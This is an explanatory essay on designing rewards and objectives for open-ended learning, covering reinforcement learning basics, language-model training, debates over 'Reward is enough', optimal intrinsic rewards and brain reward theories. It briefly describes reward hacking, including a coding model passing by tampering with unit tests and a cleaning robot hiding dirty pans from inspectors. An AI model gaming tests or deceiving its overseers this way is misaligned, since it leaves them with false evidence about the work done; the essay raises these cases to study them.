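# Objective design for open-ended intelligence: rewards for choosing goals, exploring and acting under uncertainty

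## What is an objective, and what makes learning open-ended?

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. It might be the share of photographs a program labels wrongly or the share of chess games it wins. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the objective a little each time. Ordinarily, a person chooses an objective to suit a particular task. Researchers in open-ended learning don't specify a task. They ask what objective, if any, would lead a system to find things to do for itself, explore an unfamiliar world, work out how that world behaves, and keep becoming more capable without ever finishing. There are several serious proposals, but nobody has yet shown one that works in general.

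### Agents, rewards and returns

Most of those proposals belong to reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by scoring what it does. The system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. In the standard account, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent receives an observation, updates its internal state and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation. The rule that picks the action is called the policy. In a maze, the agent may observe only the stretch of corridor ahead, and two different corners may look identical, so a good policy often has to depend on what the agent remembers as well as what it sees.

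At each step there is also a reward, a single number. Training aims at the sum of the rewards to come, and later rewards usually count for less. This sum is the discounted return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which gives the agent a slight reason to hurry. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything stops at the next step, which gives an agent with γ = 0.99 a horizon of roughly 100 steps. The horizon matters for exploration because learning about the world takes time now and increases reward only later, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to explore.

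A loss is also an objective, but training lowers it, whereas training raises a reward. The more important difference is where the data come from. To train an image classifier, an engineer collects photographs and correct labels beforehand. Each label gives the right answer, and the classifier's outputs don't affect which photograph comes next. An agent's reward scores only the action it took. Its actions also determine what it observes next, so in effect the policy collects its own training data. An agent that settles early on one corridor of the maze never collects the data that would show the other corridor is shorter.

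This is why agents have to explore, which means giving up some available reward to try actions of unknown value and learn from them. A crude way to explore is to act at random on, say, one step in ten. Murphy notes that unless someone lowers the rate over time, this rule keeps sampling every action at a constant rate, even those the agent has nothing left to learn about.

### How developers train a language model

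Language models go through both kinds of training. The first stage is text prediction. The developer assembles a very large body of text, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each actual next token (a word or a piece of one), given everything before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes this objective as a sum over the text:

log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂) + …

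A base model is trained to predict the next token of a text. The text exists before training starts and the model's predictions do not change it, so this is a loss on fixed data. *RLP* (2025) proposes adding a reward to this first stage of training, but still describes next-token prediction as the dominant method.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's account of failed training runs, sorts the next stage, post-training, by what does the judging. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model form by having it imitate example answers. Preference tuning teaches it taste. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, credits it with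 the success of ChatGPT's release.

The newest kind of post-training replaces the learned judge with a program. The model answers a question, and the program compares the answer with a reference or runs it through unit tests. The result is a verifiable reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training raises the average reward over the questions. In agent terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the observation and each token is an action. The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

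A model in this last stage gathers some of its own data, since it trains on answers it has just produced, but the questions come from a collection that somebody prepared. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) argues that preference rewards and verifiable rewards are both hard to scale because they rely on human annotation. Researchers also disagree about whether verifiable rewards can add abilities that the base model lacked.

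### Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards

Preference scores and unit tests are extrinsic rewards, which a designer or the environment attaches to the outcome of a task. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the term for rewards that use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and not hidden properties of the environment. A simple example is a bonus based on a count of how often the agent has tried an action in its current situation. The bonus is large when the count is low and shrinks as the agent repeats the action.

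Belikov's condition is probably too weak on its own. A cleaning robot could measure dust with its own camera and score itself on how little remains. That reward uses nothing hidden from the robot, but somebody still set the task of cleaning. The term is more useful if it covers only rewards that also make no reference to a task. It does not imply that the agent invented the reward. People wrote both the tallying rule and the unit tests, and the agent is no freer to change one than the other.

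### Novel and learnable

A task comes with a test of success. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes closed-ended problems as those where the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the means of checking are settled in advance. Without these, it is hard to say what a good result would look like. Much recent work starts from the definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

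They imagine a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies. An observer learns from the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. The observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however hard some future artifact is to predict, a harder one lies beyond it.
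- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Their informal example is a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. A more surprising paper always comes later, and having read the earlier ones helps.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, meets both conditions for open-endedness, novelty and learnability. The artifacts are its successive policies during training. These policies were novel because professionals would have given its winning moves a low probability. They were also learnable, because people who study its play do better against it. Training kept producing policies that could beat even a person who had learned from the previous ones.

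A television that shows pure random noise fails on novelty because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. (The noisy-TV problem, a trap for curious agents, is named after this television.) If a remote control switches the television from time to time to an arbitrary new distribution, each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so it fails on learnability.

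These verdicts depend heavily on who is watching and for how long. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing novel in AlphaGo, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

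The paper also argues that language models and similar models fail the novelty requirement, because an observer who can model a fixed training set will eventually stop being surprised. It concedes that regular retraining on new data, or clever use of the text in the model's context, would invalidate this argument. The argument has held up less well than other parts of the paper, since a model that trains on its own checked answers is not clearly learning from a fixed set.

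*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) raises the more basic objection that an agent could produce new and learnable policies forever without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy propose measuring useful information instead. They define the bit-equivalent of a level of average reward as the least information about the environment that would let an agent choose actions earning that much. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing in proportion to time.

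A row of eight slot machines does not qualify, because naming the best of eight takes at most 3 bits, however much else there is to learn about the payouts. They construct an example that passes the test, with an endless row of switches. Each switch, when on, adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward. The amounts average −1 but vary enough that about one in six switches is worth turning on. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches, and there is always another good one to find.

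Their proofs cover only settings like this, where actions earn rewards without changing the world. The definition also requires a reward to measure improvement, and an agent without a task has none. It seems safest to separate the claim that a system's products stay new and learnable from the claim that the system is becoming more capable.

Neither claim is easy to establish. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program that rewrites its own code, including the code that does the rewriting, and placed it in the tradition of open-ended exploration. They state that their results come from finite benchmarks with fixed tasks and do not establish unbounded improvement. No finite run could establish it, because the novelty condition applies to every future moment.

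### What the designer wants, what the learner receives, what the agent is after

People use the word "goal" for three things that a designer can settle separately. A company that trains a model to write code ultimately wants software that works and that its engineers can maintain. During training, the model receives a signal, say 1 if the unit tests pass and 0 if they fail. Halfway through a job, the model may be pursuing a goal that appears in neither the company's plans nor the tests, such as finding the file that contains a bug.

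When the reward signal differs from what the designer wants, the result is reward hacking. For example, the model might pass the tests by tampering with them. Murphy illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an agent rewarded for the number of paper clips it makes converts the whole world into a paper-clip factory because nobody specified the exceptions.

The reward signal and the current goal can also vary independently. In what Murphy calls a goal-conditioned problem, the policy takes a goal as an input, and the reward is 1 when the agent reaches that goal. The same reward formula works for any number of goals, whether a person, a fixed schedule or the agent chooses them.

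Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by how an outside observer judges a system's whole history. A designer might want a system to be open-ended, but this definition does not by itself give the learner a reward at each step. To provide one, they suggest putting a "proxy observer" inside the system to steer it towards products that are new and learnable. The risk is that the agent learns to score well with the proxy without making the system more open-ended. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated populations of language-model agents, uses a separate language model as the observer. That model reads the logs only afterwards and its judgments are not used as a reward, so the agents can neither see them nor optimise for them.

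### A robot in a building with four rooms

A toy example makes the proposals easier to compare. A robot is in a building with four rooms. It has no task, and it can go to any room and stay for any length of time. Its designer hopes it will be competent when it eventually gets a task, and has to decide what reward to give it until then.

The sizes below are in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Doubling the number of possibilities adds one bit, so 8 equally likely possibilities give 3 bits and 1,024 give 10.

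| Room | What is in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Blank room | Bare walls; nothing ever changes | 0 bits |
| Screen room | A screen that shows one of 1,024 images at each step, at random and all equally likely | 10 bits at every step |
| Button room | A box with 8 buttons; each button always brings up the same one of 8 pictures, but the robot does not know which | 3 bits per untried button, 24 in all |
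| Hall | 16 doors, any of which the robot can reach with a single action | 4 bits |

The numbers measure different things. On the screen, the 10 bits measure uncertainty that returns in full at every step, because past images carry no information about the next. In the button room, the 24 bits measure ignorance that the robot can remove. If every picture is equally likely for every button, there are 8⁸ possible rules, about 16.8 million, and eight presses are enough to identify the right one. In the hall, the robot knows where each action leads, and the 4 bits measure the range of results it can bring about at will, the quantity used in a proposal called empowerment.

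For any reward the designer might choose, we can ask which room the robot would go to and whether it would ever have a reason to leave.

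## Is maximising one reward enough for general intelligence?

One possible answer to the designer of the four-room robot is that the choice of reward hardly matters. If the robot lived somewhere far more complicated, it would have to become intelligent to earn much reward, even for something simple. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), by four DeepMind researchers, makes the best-known case for this view.

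The claim in "Reward is enough" is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004. The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number over time. "Reward is enough" holds that maximising even a simple reward in a rich environment would produce perception, language, social skill and the rest of intelligence. Neither claim implies the other, since every goal might have a matching reward that no learner ever manages to earn, and hunger alone might make an animal intelligent even if some other goals have no matching reward.

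### What a single reward can express

To test the reward hypothesis, we need to say what a goal is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles between histories. They prove that a sum of rewards can represent such preferences if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from the classic theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

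- **Completeness:** for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if you prefer A to B, you still prefer it when a coin flip might replace either one with the same third option.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in your ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

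These four conditions guarantee that we can give each whole history a number, its utility, and rank gambles by their average utility. We could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But computing this reward may require remembering the entire history, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action.

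The fifth condition makes a Markov reward possible, and it concerns time. Let A and B be two possible futures, let t be a step that comes before either of them, and write u for utility. The condition is:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

Adding a step t at the start of two futures can't reverse their order, but it may shrink the gap between them, and it must shrink every gap by the same factor, γ(t). Suppose that γ(t) is 1, that t is an hour's wait, and that a fair coin decides whether you get a concert or a sandwich. The condition requires you not to care whether the wait comes before the concert or before the sandwich, however much you prefer concerts. With all five conditions, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. This is the discounted return, except that the discount may vary from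 step to step.

Some ordinary-looking instructions violate the condition on time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions. We can picture the states as a left room and a right room, each with levers 1 and 2. Pulling either lever moves the agent to the other room. The agent starts on the left, and γ is 0.9. The instruction is to use a different lever in each room, and it doesn't matter which lever goes with which room.

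L₁ and L₂ are the rewards for pulling each lever in the left room, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the right room. The agent is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its discounted total is the left-hand reward times 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 5.26, plus the right-hand reward times γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = 4.74.

| Lever on the left | Lever on the right | Wanted? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 5.26 L₁ + 4.74 R₂ |
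| 2 | 1 | Yes | 5.26 L₂ + 4.74 R₁ |
| 1 | 1 | No | 5.26 L₁ + 4.74 R₁ |
| 2 | 2 | No | 5.26 L₂ + 4.74 R₂ |

Whatever the four rewards are, the returns of the two wanted policies have the same sum as the returns of the two unwanted ones. So the wanted policies can't both have higher returns than both unwanted policies.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the condition on time. Under the instruction, lever 2 on the right is better after lever 1 on the left, and lever 1 is better after lever 2. The first pull therefore reverses the preference between the second pulls, which γ(t) can't do. If the agent's state includes the last lever it pulled, a reward of 1 for switching levers produces the wanted behaviour. The example is therefore evidence against rewards that can't depend on earlier actions, but not against using a single number as the reward.

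Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward could single out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will enter may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance.

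### Several objectives at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to using a single number (a scalar) as the reward at all. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and much else, and a household robot would have to balance speed against safety. Silver and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of such objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose a robot has three ways to cook dinner. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a compromise scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always gets a total of 4, while the better of the two extremes gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise.

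They add that a single number can't represent strict priorities, such as a rule that speed matters only when choosing between equally safe plans. An agent that scores each objective separately can also adjust quickly when its priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has little information to adjust with.

The best reply is that a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If we score each dinner by the lower of its two marks, the compromise gets 4 and the extremes get 0. Over a long task, the agent may again need memory, this time to keep running totals. Strict priorities are different because they violate continuity. Someone who really put safety strictly ahead of speed would accept any delay for even the smallest gain in safety.

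Bowling and colleagues show that a hard limit on an average violates independence, because adding the same chance of a third outcome to two plans can reverse which one is preferred. Suppose a robot waiter should carry as many trays as possible while averaging no more than one spill per shift. Plan A carries 4 trays with 1 spill, and plan B carries 10 trays with 2 spills, so A is preferred because only A is within the limit. If a coin flip before each shift decides whether the robot stays switched off, plan A averages 2 trays and half a spill, while plan B averages 5 trays and 1 spill. Both plans are now within the limit, so B is preferred because it carries more trays.

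One could still reasonably object that people do set limits like this and that the conditions are too strict, but that disagreement is about what counts as a rational goal.

Vamplew and colleagues also consider the reply that an agent with one outer reward might develop several inner ones, much as evolution gave animals hunger and pain. They answer that the agent would have to modify its own structure, and that it is more practical for people to design the separate objectives. This seems right as engineering advice, but it doesn't show that one reward is insufficient in principle.

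Several rewards together can separate some policies that a single Markov reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) returns to the two-state world and gives the agent two rewards, +1 and −1, each time it uses lever 2. The agent passes if the first total is at least 2 and the second is at least −8, so its discounted use of lever 2 must lie between 2 and 8. The wanted policies score 4.74 and 5.26 and pass, while the unwanted ones score 0 and 10 and fail. Miura proves that for any sets of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, some set of rewards and thresholds separates them, as long as the two groups differ in what the agent does.

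The result has three weaknesses. It may need as many rewards as there are bad policies, and a world with 20 rooms and two levers already has over a million policies. The thresholds also sort only the policies on the list, so an agent that picked its lever at random at every step would average 5 and pass, even though it ignores the instruction. Finally, an agent that only has to clear thresholds has no reason to improve after that, which is a serious drawback if the aim is endless learning.

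### From one reward to many abilities

Even if one number could express every goal, the claim that maximising one reward is enough for general intelligence would need a separate argument. Silver and colleagues treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and represent the goal as a reward. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness. To score well, it has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they are. It would do better if it could also understand conversation, which might warn it of a coming mess, and persuade young children to make less mess. Each ability helps with cleaning, so a policy that achieves the greatest possible cleanliness must include them all.

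The robot in the example needs language and memory even though nobody rewards it for either. This is the point, since anyone can produce a particular behaviour by rewarding it directly.

"Reward is enough" also argues that many different rewards would have much the same effect. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, recruit people to help, quarry stone and eventually build a corporation. Because these demands come from the environment, an agent pursuing another simple reward would face many of the same ones.

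So far the argument describes only the best possible policy. The last step is the conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a complex environment would acquire these abilities in practice. The main evidence in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Its reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for any of them. The paper acknowledges that games like Go are far narrower than the environments animals face.

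### Shortcuts and dead ends

The kitchen example depends on the word "must", but the robot could lock the children out instead of reasoning with them. That would keep the kitchen cleaner and take no language and hardly any social skill. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues suggest that occasional human inspections could supply the cleanliness score, in which case the robot could also score well by hiding the dirty pans. A reward draws out an ability only when there is no easier way to get the same score, and in a complicated world a designer can rarely be sure of that. *Reward is not enough* (2022), a critique that starts from the same kitchen robot, suggests that the original paper may have been a deliberate provocation.

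The best policy may also be impossible to find in practice. Suppose a door with 8 buttons opens, and gives the agent its only reward, after one particular sequence of ten presses. The reward expresses the goal perfectly, but there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences, a little over a billion, and each failure rules out only one. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

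"Reward is enough" accepts that a good agent doesn't have to learn from the reward alone. It can learn to predict future reward, build a model of its surroundings or watch other agents. Some knowledge must be innate, because a newborn gazelle needs to run from a lion before it has had time to learn how. These concessions are sensible, but they change what "enough" means. The single reward still defines success, while much of the agent's knowledge comes from other signals or its built-in design. On this reading, an intrinsic reward for exploring would be compatible with the claim.

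Precup has since become less convinced. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) argues that reward is "not quite enough" when the agent's current observation leaves out something it needs to know. People in that position write notes or tidy their desks, and expert Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen even when they could do it in their heads. Such actions earn no reward at the time but make later actions easier. The usual learning rule treats the missing information as noise, so an agent will struggle to connect writing a note with the reward that eventually follows.

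Harutyunyan and colleagues propose a second principle, coherence, which is a drive towards a good fit between the agent and its surroundings. They agree that the resulting behaviour may and should earn more reward, but they disagree with the 2021 paper about what would lead an agent to learn that behaviour. They make a good case that note-taking is hard to learn from reward. Their case for a separate principle is less developed, because they only sketch the mathematics of coherence and leave the full theory to later work.

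### How much does the environment explain?

How much intelligence a reward produces depends heavily on the environment. Suppose the four-room robot earns 1 whenever a particular picture appears on the box in the button room, and one of the buttons brings up that picture. The robot needs at most eight presses to find that button, and the best policy is then to press it forever. It never has to learn what the other buttons do or go near the hall. This reward is about as simple as the one for pebbles, and it produces almost no intelligence because the robot needs almost none to maximise it in this building.

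The explanation therefore depends heavily on the phrase "rich environment", which has no independent definition. If an agent on a pebble beach never learned to talk, a defender could always say that the beach was not rich enough. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complains that its authors repeat that reward is enough without offering specific evidence. This criticism is too harsh on the AlphaZero example but fair to make of the squirrel, because we can describe almost any successful behaviour, after the fact, as maximising something.

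Silver and colleagues respond that the details of the environment shape which abilities appear, but that some form of intelligence appears regardless. They point out that human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. But every human culture contains people who already talk, teach and use tools, so these environments differ less than they seem to. Squirrels are harder to explain, because they live in the same natural world as people and have plenty of reason to gather more food, yet have never built machines to do it. This is probably because a squirrel's brain is limited, in which case the learner's capacity matters at least as much as the reward.

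The claim that almost any reward is enough for general intelligence implies that the choice of reward explains little about why one agent becomes intelligent and another doesn't. If rewards for satisfying hunger, keeping things clean and collecting pebbles would all lead to similar abilities, the environment and the learner explain most of the difference. A useful experiment would hold the environment and the learner fixed, vary the reward, and record which unrewarded abilities appear.

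### Which reward?

None of this shows which reward a designer should choose. Vamplew and colleagues observe that the pebble collector closely resembles Bostrom's paper-clip maker, and that Silver and colleagues give no guidance on what reward would suit an AI meant to serve people. If many rewards lead to similar abilities, the choice of reward matters mainly because it affects how the agent uses those abilities.

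The best-known formal measure of intelligence doesn't help with the choice either. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007, and it scores a policy π by adding up its performance in every computable environment μ:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Every environment sends the agent a reward with each observation. The same building with two different reward rules therefore counts as two environments, and the four-room building gets no score because it has no reward. The sum measures how well an agent pursues the rewards it receives, averaged over all environments, but it doesn't specify what an agent should pursue when it receives none.

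In 2026, McCane proposed a canonical reward called intervention complexity. It would spare the designer from choosing a reward, but someone would still have to show that an agent pursuing it becomes good at other things.

Silver and Sutton, two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough*, have now founded companies based on its idea, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab respectively. Both also argue against using human judgement as the reward. The companies are evidence of their founders' confidence, but better evidence for the conjecture would be an agent, trained on one simple reward, that acquired a wide range of abilities nobody had rewarded or demonstrated. In 2025 Sutton presented a design for such an agent, OaK (short for options and knowledge). It would set itself subproblems, learn a skill for solving each one, and plan using what it had learned about those skills. The agent would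 choose the subproblems, but the main reward would still come from outside the agent.

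## Where could a general-purpose reward come from?

A designer who can't decide which reward to give an agent could try many and keep the best. This requires a second measure, separate from the reward, of how well the agent's life went. Evolution works roughly this way. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but animals don't receive a reward signal for each descendant. Instead, they feel hunger, pain and curiosity, which guide their behaviour long before they have any descendants.

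### Searching for a reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this arrangement into a search problem, which they call the optimal reward framework and first presented in 2009. It has four parts: a learning agent, a set of reward functions the agent could use, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F, which scores a whole lifetime h. The best reward, r*, is then:

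r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h), where h is the life of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment

In the inner search, the agent spends its life looking for behaviour that earns more reward, without access to F. The outer search looks for the reward that leads agents to the highest average F by the end of their lives.

The set of candidates has to include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent as fitness accrues. If fitness is the number of children, for example, the agent receives 1 at each birth. The best reward in the set can therefore never do worse than the fitness-based reward, and it often does better because learners are limited. An agent with unlimited time, a stable environment, a reliable learning method and a full view of its situation would eventually find the fittest behaviour from the fitness-based reward alone, but an agent with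 a short life may die before finding it.

For the robot in the four rooms, fitness would be its score on the task it eventually gets, and its life would include the long wait beforehand. The best reward for the wait depends on which tasks are likely. If they usually involve the pictures on the box, the search would favour rewards that send the robot to the button room, but if they involve getting through doors, it might favour rewards that send the robot to the hall. The designer still has to specify the fitness function and the range of environments.

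### Boxes and worms

In the first of two experiments, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box can hold food. When the agent opens one, it has one step to eat the food before it escapes, and the box then stays open for about ten steps. Fitness is the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments.

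In one version, food is available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In a harsher version, life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first half, so the agent cannot raise its fitness during that time. The best reward for the harsher version gives 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal, −0.05 for ordinary hunger, and only −0.01 for being hungry while a box is half-open. That small difference makes opening boxes worthwhile even when they are empty. The agent therefore learns to open them and to move between them, so it is ready when the food arrives.

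In both versions, agents with the best reward ate more than agents with the best fitness-based reward. They ran back and forth between the two boxes, while the fitness-based agents mostly waited beside one for it to close. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

The second experiment has three dead-end corridors and one worm, which the agent can see only when it reaches the worm's square. Once the agent eats it, another worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, at random. The agent plans with a learned model that wrongly assumes its current observation contains everything relevant, so it can't keep track of which corridors it has checked. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum:

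reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so the second term favours actions it has not taken there recently.

| Reward | a | b | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

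Rewarding the agent only for eating was much worse than giving it no reward. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck, whereas the random agent kept moving. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on eating, and it led the agent to search the corridors systematically.

The contrast is this large partly because the learner is so weak. An agent that remembered where it had looked could probably have planned a sensible search from the food reward alone. The idea of curiosity also came from the researchers, who supplied the formula for neglected actions and used the reward search only to find its weight.

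Singh and colleagues argue that a shaping reward, a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, would not have been enough. The effect of such a bonus fades as the agent learns, so the effect of a bonus for opening boxes might disappear before any food appeared. In the corridors, the agent needed a permanent change in behaviour.

### Why the difference is one of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only by degree. Eating seems typically extrinsic and playing with boxes typically intrinsic, but the best reward function rewards both because agents that pursue them end up fitter. Eating

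 increases fitness directly, while play does so less directly. On their account, even sex only predicts reproductive success. A designer can still ask whether a reward refers to a task, but that doesn't determine whether the reward produces competence.

The animal evidence fits this view. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place rather than eat. Evolution probably built in the reward for exploring, as it did the reward for eating. Another explanation was that animals learn to value exploring because it has led to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this. A learned reward also wears off unless it keeps occurring with the original reward, and the appeal of exploring does not wear off.

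### Evolving rewards in a simulated ecosystem

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) uses survival instead of an explicit fitness function. His simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, reproduce and can starve. They share one policy, which keeps learning throughout. Their reward has seven parts, each scaled by a coefficient: food, offspring, pain and four kinds of item or service that Ents can exchange.

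An Ent inherits its reward coefficients from its mother, along with the amount of each reward an Ent is expected to have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its own totals with those expectations. If it has collected more of a reward than expected, it passes on a slightly higher coefficient for that reward, and if less, a slightly lower one. Only the coefficient for pain stays fixed. This rule alone would reinforce bad habits as readily as good ones. It works because Ents with harmful habits have fewer offspring and so pass on fewer adjustments.

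To test the rule, Bailey first trained the Ents to collect useless coins. He then increased the supply of coins until collecting them left too little time for food and mating. In other runs, the coins acted as vitamins, which gave energy and made reproduction more likely, or as poisons, which did the reverse.

| What the Ents could collect | Reward coefficients | Populations that survived |
|---|---|---|
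| Useless coins | Fixed | 0 of 80 |
| Useless coins | Updated | 18 of 22 |
| Vitamins | Updated | 12 of 12 |
| Weaker poison, slow increase | Updated | 9 of 12 |
| Stronger poison, fast increase | Updated | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards delayed the collapse but never prevented it. When rewards were updated, the coefficient for a coin fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04 on average, and the surviving Ents picked up nearby coins without abandoning food for them. The coefficient for vitamins rose to its maximum of 1, even in a population that had never encountered vitamins and started with a coefficient of 0.001, while the coefficient for useless coins stayed near zero.

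The updates can be too slow for a changing world, as happened with the stronger poison. Letting the Ents' bodies evolve as well was risky. Nine of 12 such populations survived a slow increase in coins, but none of 12 survived a fast one. Reward hacking is another danger, because a policy that collects more of a reward can raise that reward's coefficient. Bailey found no systematic rise under constant conditions, possibly because the need to survive prevented it.

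This is good evidence that a population can correct a bad reward without anyone defining success, but weaker evidence for a general-purpose reward. Bailey chose the seven parts and their starting values, and the rule can't add an eighth. The Ents mostly learned what to pick up, a modest gain in competence.

### The brain's steering system

Evolution has searched for far longer, and some of the results may be visible in the brain. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, formerly of DeepMind's neuroscience team, describes one theory of how the brain's rewards work. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposed the theory, which divides the brain into two systems. In his account, the learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly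 the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies rewards and other training signals. It has crude senses of its own, including a visual system that detects motion, faces and threats.

A hardwired system has trouble rewarding anything the genome couldn't anticipate. You may feel ashamed of a mistake you made in front of a scientist you admire, but no gene can specify which of your neurons will come to represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes a solution using learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Suppose a small dark shape rushes towards you and an innate circuit makes you flinch. One Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the learning subsystem just beforehand. If the concept of a spider helps with the prediction, its connection to the predictor stays. Later, when somebody tells you there's a spider on your back, the predictor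 responds even though you haven't seen one. The steering subsystem can then compute a reward from the predicted flinch alone, without any concept of a spider. Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

Several findings fit the theory. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain showed a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if those regions hold a lot of special-purpose wiring. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of their learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song memorised from an older bird, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate.

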